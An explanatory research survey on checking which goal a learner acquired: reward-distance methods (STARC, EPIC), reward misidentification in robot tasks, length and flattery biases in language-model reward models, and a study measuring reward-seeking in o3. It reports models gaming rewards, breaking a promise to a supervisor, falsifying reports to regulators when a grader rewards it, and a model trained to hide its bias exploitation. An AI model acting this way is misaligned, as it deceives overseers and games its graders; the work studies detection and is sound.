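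$$p < \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

In the two-outcome example, $g$ is 0.2 and $l$ is 1.8, so the threshold is again 10%. If a new sandwich recipe offers a possible gain of 1 but a possible loss of 10,000 from poisoning someone, the threshold is about one in 10,000, and it is reasonable to reject many good recipes. The same caution would be pointless for a robot that chooses background music. The objection is therefore right about worst-case rules that ignore probabilities, but it is much weaker when mistakes are very harmful or the familiar option is almost as good.

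By asking questions, a learner can recover some of the reward it loses by being cautious. If $p$ is 5%, a learner that can't ask does best with $a$, and its average regret is $0.05 \times 1.8 = 0.09$. Asking for a reliable answer is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.09. The answer is worth 0.18 when $p$ is 10%, but only 0.0018 when $p$ is 0.1%. A learner with even a rough idea of $p$ could act on its own in most new cases and ask only about the close or dangerous ones.

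The objection is strongest when the person wants something that doesn't exist yet. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The cure has to be new, but the system could still look for it by familiar means, such as renting computers, and avoid drastic ones, such as building robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. To do this, the system must know in which respects the person wants something new, which it may also be unable to tell from its past examples.

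## Testing which goal or concept was learned

Developers usually test a system on examples that they kept back from training. This catches a system that has only memorised its training examples, but it can't show which of the goals or concepts that fit those examples the system learned, because they will mostly agree on other examples collected in the same way. For example, if 1,000 test photographs showed every tank but one under cloud and every scene without a tank in sun, a network that had learned to detect dark pictures instead of tanks would still score 99.9%.

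A held-out set can also miss errors in a learned reward, because an agent will try to make the reward as high as possible. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this takes the agent into situations unlike those in the held-out set. The reward may be accurate for every path that people compared but wrong for the path the agent takes.

### Comparing a learned reward with the true one

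Researchers who build a benchmark choose the true reward, so they can compare the learned reward with it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rescaling a reward can change its values a lot without changing any preferences, and a tiny change in values can reverse a preference.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) removes the three differences between reward functions that don't affect how they rank policies (potential shaping, outcome redistribution and positive scaling), then measures the remaining difference.

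The first step deals with shaping and redistribution. Choose any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the value of following it from state $s$. The standardised reward is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s)\big].$$

Averaging over the outcomes removes the effect of redistributing reward among them. Shaping by a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward and lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$ in every state $s$, so the two changes cancel.

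The second step divides $c(R)$ by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that scale no longer matters. The third measures half the distance between the two results:

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|} \right\|.$$

The factor of one half, as in Skalse and Abate's standard version, makes the distance range from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking).

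To illustrate with the two-outcome example, suppose there is no further reward after the choice and the fixed policy takes actions $a$ and $b$ equally often. Each pair of numbers below gives the entries for $a$ and $b$.

| Step | First reward, even odds | Second reward, even odds | First reward, new odds | Second reward, new odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over outcomes | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | −1.4, 0.4 |
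| Subtract the state's value | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.1, −0.1 | −0.9, 0.9 |
| Divide by the length | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

The results are identical at even odds, so the distance is 0, but at the new odds they point in opposite directions and the distance is 1, the maximum. A benchmark that measured the distance only in the original environment would therefore give the learned reward a perfect score. Researchers need to use the other environment's dynamics in the first step to find out whether the reward is safe to use there.

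A distance is *sound* if a small value guarantees a small loss. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the values of a policy under the true and learned rewards. Soundness means that there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2).$$

The left side is the true value lost by moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, and the bracket is the largest possible loss. A distance is *complete* if the reverse also holds, so that a large distance means some such move would lose a lot of true value. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances are both sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors. The theorems don't guarantee that the constants are small, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't translate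 directly into a particular loss.

### The earlier EPIC distance

The best-known earlier method is EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC also removes shaping, but by averaging over a fixed distribution of states and actions, without using the environment's dynamics. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

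EPIC doesn't remove outcome redistribution, so it can give a positive distance to rewards that rank every policy identically. It can also give a small distance to rewards that differ seriously. Suppose action $a$ has two equally likely outcomes. One reward gives them values of 1,000 and −999, which average 0.5, and another gives them 1,000 and −999.4, which average 0.3. If both give action $b$ a value of 0.4, then $a$ is best under the first reward and $b$ is best under the second, so the STARC distance is 1. But the two sets of values are almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance is close to 0.

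Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret, but the limit grows with the size of the individual rewards. In this example, an error of 0.1 is tiny compared with 1,000, yet it is the most the agent could lose by choosing badly. Skalse and colleagues sensibly argue that comparing the error with this maximum loss matters more.

An advantage of ignoring the dynamics is that EPIC can detect differences between rewards that would matter in environments nobody has specified yet. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards have the same best policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends. On a slippery floor, only one of them makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, but a test only on a floor that isn't slippery could have missed the difference.

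However, EPIC may have to evaluate steps that can't happen in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such steps, and proposes a distance called DARD that takes the dynamics into account. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when only a few of the possible steps are available.

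In small random environments, STARC predicted regret best. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards, its correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. It was less accurate in a simulation of a robot arm, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, and 1.71 between the true reward and its opposite. The correct distances were 0 and 2. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, so they could help to choose between learned rewards, but they weren't accurate enough to confirm that one was correct.

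### Training a fresh agent on the learned reward

Outside benchmarks, developers usually don't have the true reward to compare with the learned one, but they can train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead them. Training may fail even though the learned reward is right, or the agent may behave well for now even though the reward is wrong. For example, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B, the agent will go to A until A becomes unavailable. Then it will go to C, the person's last choice.

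A learned reward should be tested by training a new agent on it from scratch, because some methods train a reward and an agent together, and the reward may be accurate only about what that agent does. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall.

| Reward | Agent trained with the reward | Fresh agent, same maze | Fresh agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
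| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned with an agent, from states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned with an agent, from states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The original agents did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, so anyone who watched only the original agents would have approved both bad rewards.

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to make their own method fail. It was the same as the true reward except at one spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 when measured on an expert's routes, because the expert never went near that spot. The distance was 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random movements. New agents trained on this reward scored −30.4. So even a direct comparison with the true reward depends on which situations the researchers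 include.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a learned reward can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still lead to poor behaviour. They trained small neural networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons of paths for each of three robot tasks. They then tested each network on comparisons that were not in its training data, and trained a new agent on the network's learned reward.

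| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

To check that the failing agent's training hadn't gone wrong, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both that agent and one trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the failing agent scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4, so the failing agent's behavior fit the learned reward. If the agent trained on the true reward had scored higher, the fault would have been in the failing agent's training.

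In the feeding task, nearly all the training paths approached the person's mouth from the front. These paths fitted both the goal of minimising the spoon's distance from the mouth and the goal of making its position relative to the mouth as low a number as possible. Distance can't go below zero, but the relative position becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the data, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

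Better accuracy didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. When the comparisons contained mistakes, some networks that were 99.5% accurate produced worse agents than networks that had less data and were 98.5% accurate. Leaving out information also made behaviour worse. When the network couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

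Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for entering situations unlike the training data. This made its behaviour worse, because the penalty gave it something else to exploit. They suspect a different penalty would work. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem for learners that can't collect new data.

These experiments used small networks. Making the networks larger didn't consistently help, and the same kind of error still affects much larger models, though a modern model might well guess better what people want from a spoon.

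### Reward models for language models

Companies that train language models also learn rewards from comparisons. They train a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer. The gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer, by the formula for noisy comparisons of paths with $\beta = 1$. The companies then train their language models to produce answers that score highly.

A small error in the score can do a lot of damage at this stage. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 for every word. If two equally good answers differ by 50 words, the predicted chance that people prefer the longer one rises only from 50% to 52.5%, which would hardly affect accuracy on held-out comparisons. But a language model that learned to add 1,000 empty words would gain 2 points, and the reward model would then predict that people prefer the padded answer 88% of the time.

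Researchers look for such errors using pairs of answers in which a surface feature favors the worse one. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the benchmark RM-Bench-Hard, which contains pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. It also uses JudgeBiasBench, which tests for bias involving seven superficial qualities, including length, assertiveness, appeals to authority and agreement with the user.

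*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models that predict people's preferences favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1%. A preference for structure isn't necessarily wrong, since people often like lists and headings too. The results for vagueness and jargon are more worrying, because the models' miscalibration exceeded 50% for both.

These biases have persisted through several generations of models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds them in state-of-the-art reward models, along with a preference for the writing style of particular language models. A reward model built from one of these language models may therefore overrate answers from the same model family.

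Some errors come from underdetermination and others from the labels themselves. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the answers people prefer in the training data are disproportionately long, so "better" and "longer" fit many of the same comparisons. Adding more pairs in which the shorter answer is better would help to separate the two. But the paper also cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of what people prefer. A reward model that favours flattery may therefore have learned the labelled preferences accurately, and this behaviour would be scored as correct on held-out comparisons by the same people.

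Several methods try to correct a reward model without new labels. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, intervenes as the model scores an answer, to reduce the effect of five style features, such as the number of characters and paragraphs. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can increase reliance on another. If length, confidence and agreement all correlate with quality in the data, a reward model that can no longer use length may rely more on the other two. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a drop in length bias is an improvement unless they also measure biases they weren't trying to correct.

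Another approach, which may take less work, is to compare several reward models. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distance from one another, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be correct. This makes sense if the rewards come from different data or methods, but reward models trained on the same comparisons have the same weakness as an ordinary ensemble. According to *One Bias After Another*, the style bias it describes probably affects any reward model trained on the popular public datasets, so a large group of such models could agree and still be wrong.

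### Separating the grader from the user

During training, a program or reward model grades a language model's work. The goals "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, just as truth and the labeller's judgement match when every label is correct. Changing a surface feature can expose a preference for long answers but not a desire to please the grader, so Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model believed about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and the full account is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

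In one of the researchers' examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought a grader would reward that. The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented a claim about what the grader rewarded as established fact. They did not put the claim in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents never described how AI models behaved, because that would have given the models something to imitate.

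Teaching a model one belief wasn't enough. If it learned that the grader liked a certain style of code and began to use it, it might have been pleasing the grader, or it might have assumed that users liked the same style. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the two against each other:

1. Teach one copy of the model that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the opposite.
2. Teach a second copy the reverse.
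3. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses $f$.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, had no right answer. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, with an imaginary EU law.

They first tried the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right goal each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing copy slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on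 programming tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the trend was clear on some sets and weak or uncertain on others. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed much less.

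Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader wants the task finished and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

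Before it received any of these documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. The change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions learning the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found that none accounted for the trend. But the method can't show whether the grader's approval is a model's final goal or a means to another goal. It also compares only the authorities the researchers chose, and one they left out might influence a model more.

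The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The later experiment found no such effect in Olmo 3, which could mean that the model didn't seek reward or that it hadn't absorbed the beliefs well enough to act on them.

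Reading a model's reasoning is simpler but can miss cases, just as the rule a model states for a puzzle is limited evidence of how it solved the puzzle. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass supports a conclusion only about cases like those in the test. If a learner would fail 1% of the distinguishing cases from some source, it would still pass 300 randomly chosen ones in a row about 5% of the time. After 300 passes, developers can be fairly confident that the failure rate for that source is below about 1%. But they can't tell whether the learner has learned a rival goal that differs from the intended one only on cases the source never produces. For a learned reward, a pass also applies only to the dynamics and discount factor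 used in the test.

Developers can no longer rely on a test once they have used it to correct the learner. If they train a reward model on pairs of long and short answers, a better score on similar pairs may mean only that it has learned to handle such pairs. They need to test it on cases that they didn't use for the correction.

Researchers can check a test by training a known goal into a model and seeing whether the test detects it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model for this purpose, trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it does so. If a test misses a planted goal, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. But a goal added with a little extra training may be easier to find than one that developed over a long training run, so a test that detects a planted goal could still miss the other kind.

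Some failures, like the spinning robot arm, are obvious to anyone who watches. Others show up when the learned reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the results gets worse. A model whose goal is to please its grader may show neither sign, because it behaves well whenever it predicts that good behaviour will earn reward. Someone who tested the late version of o3 only after it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time.
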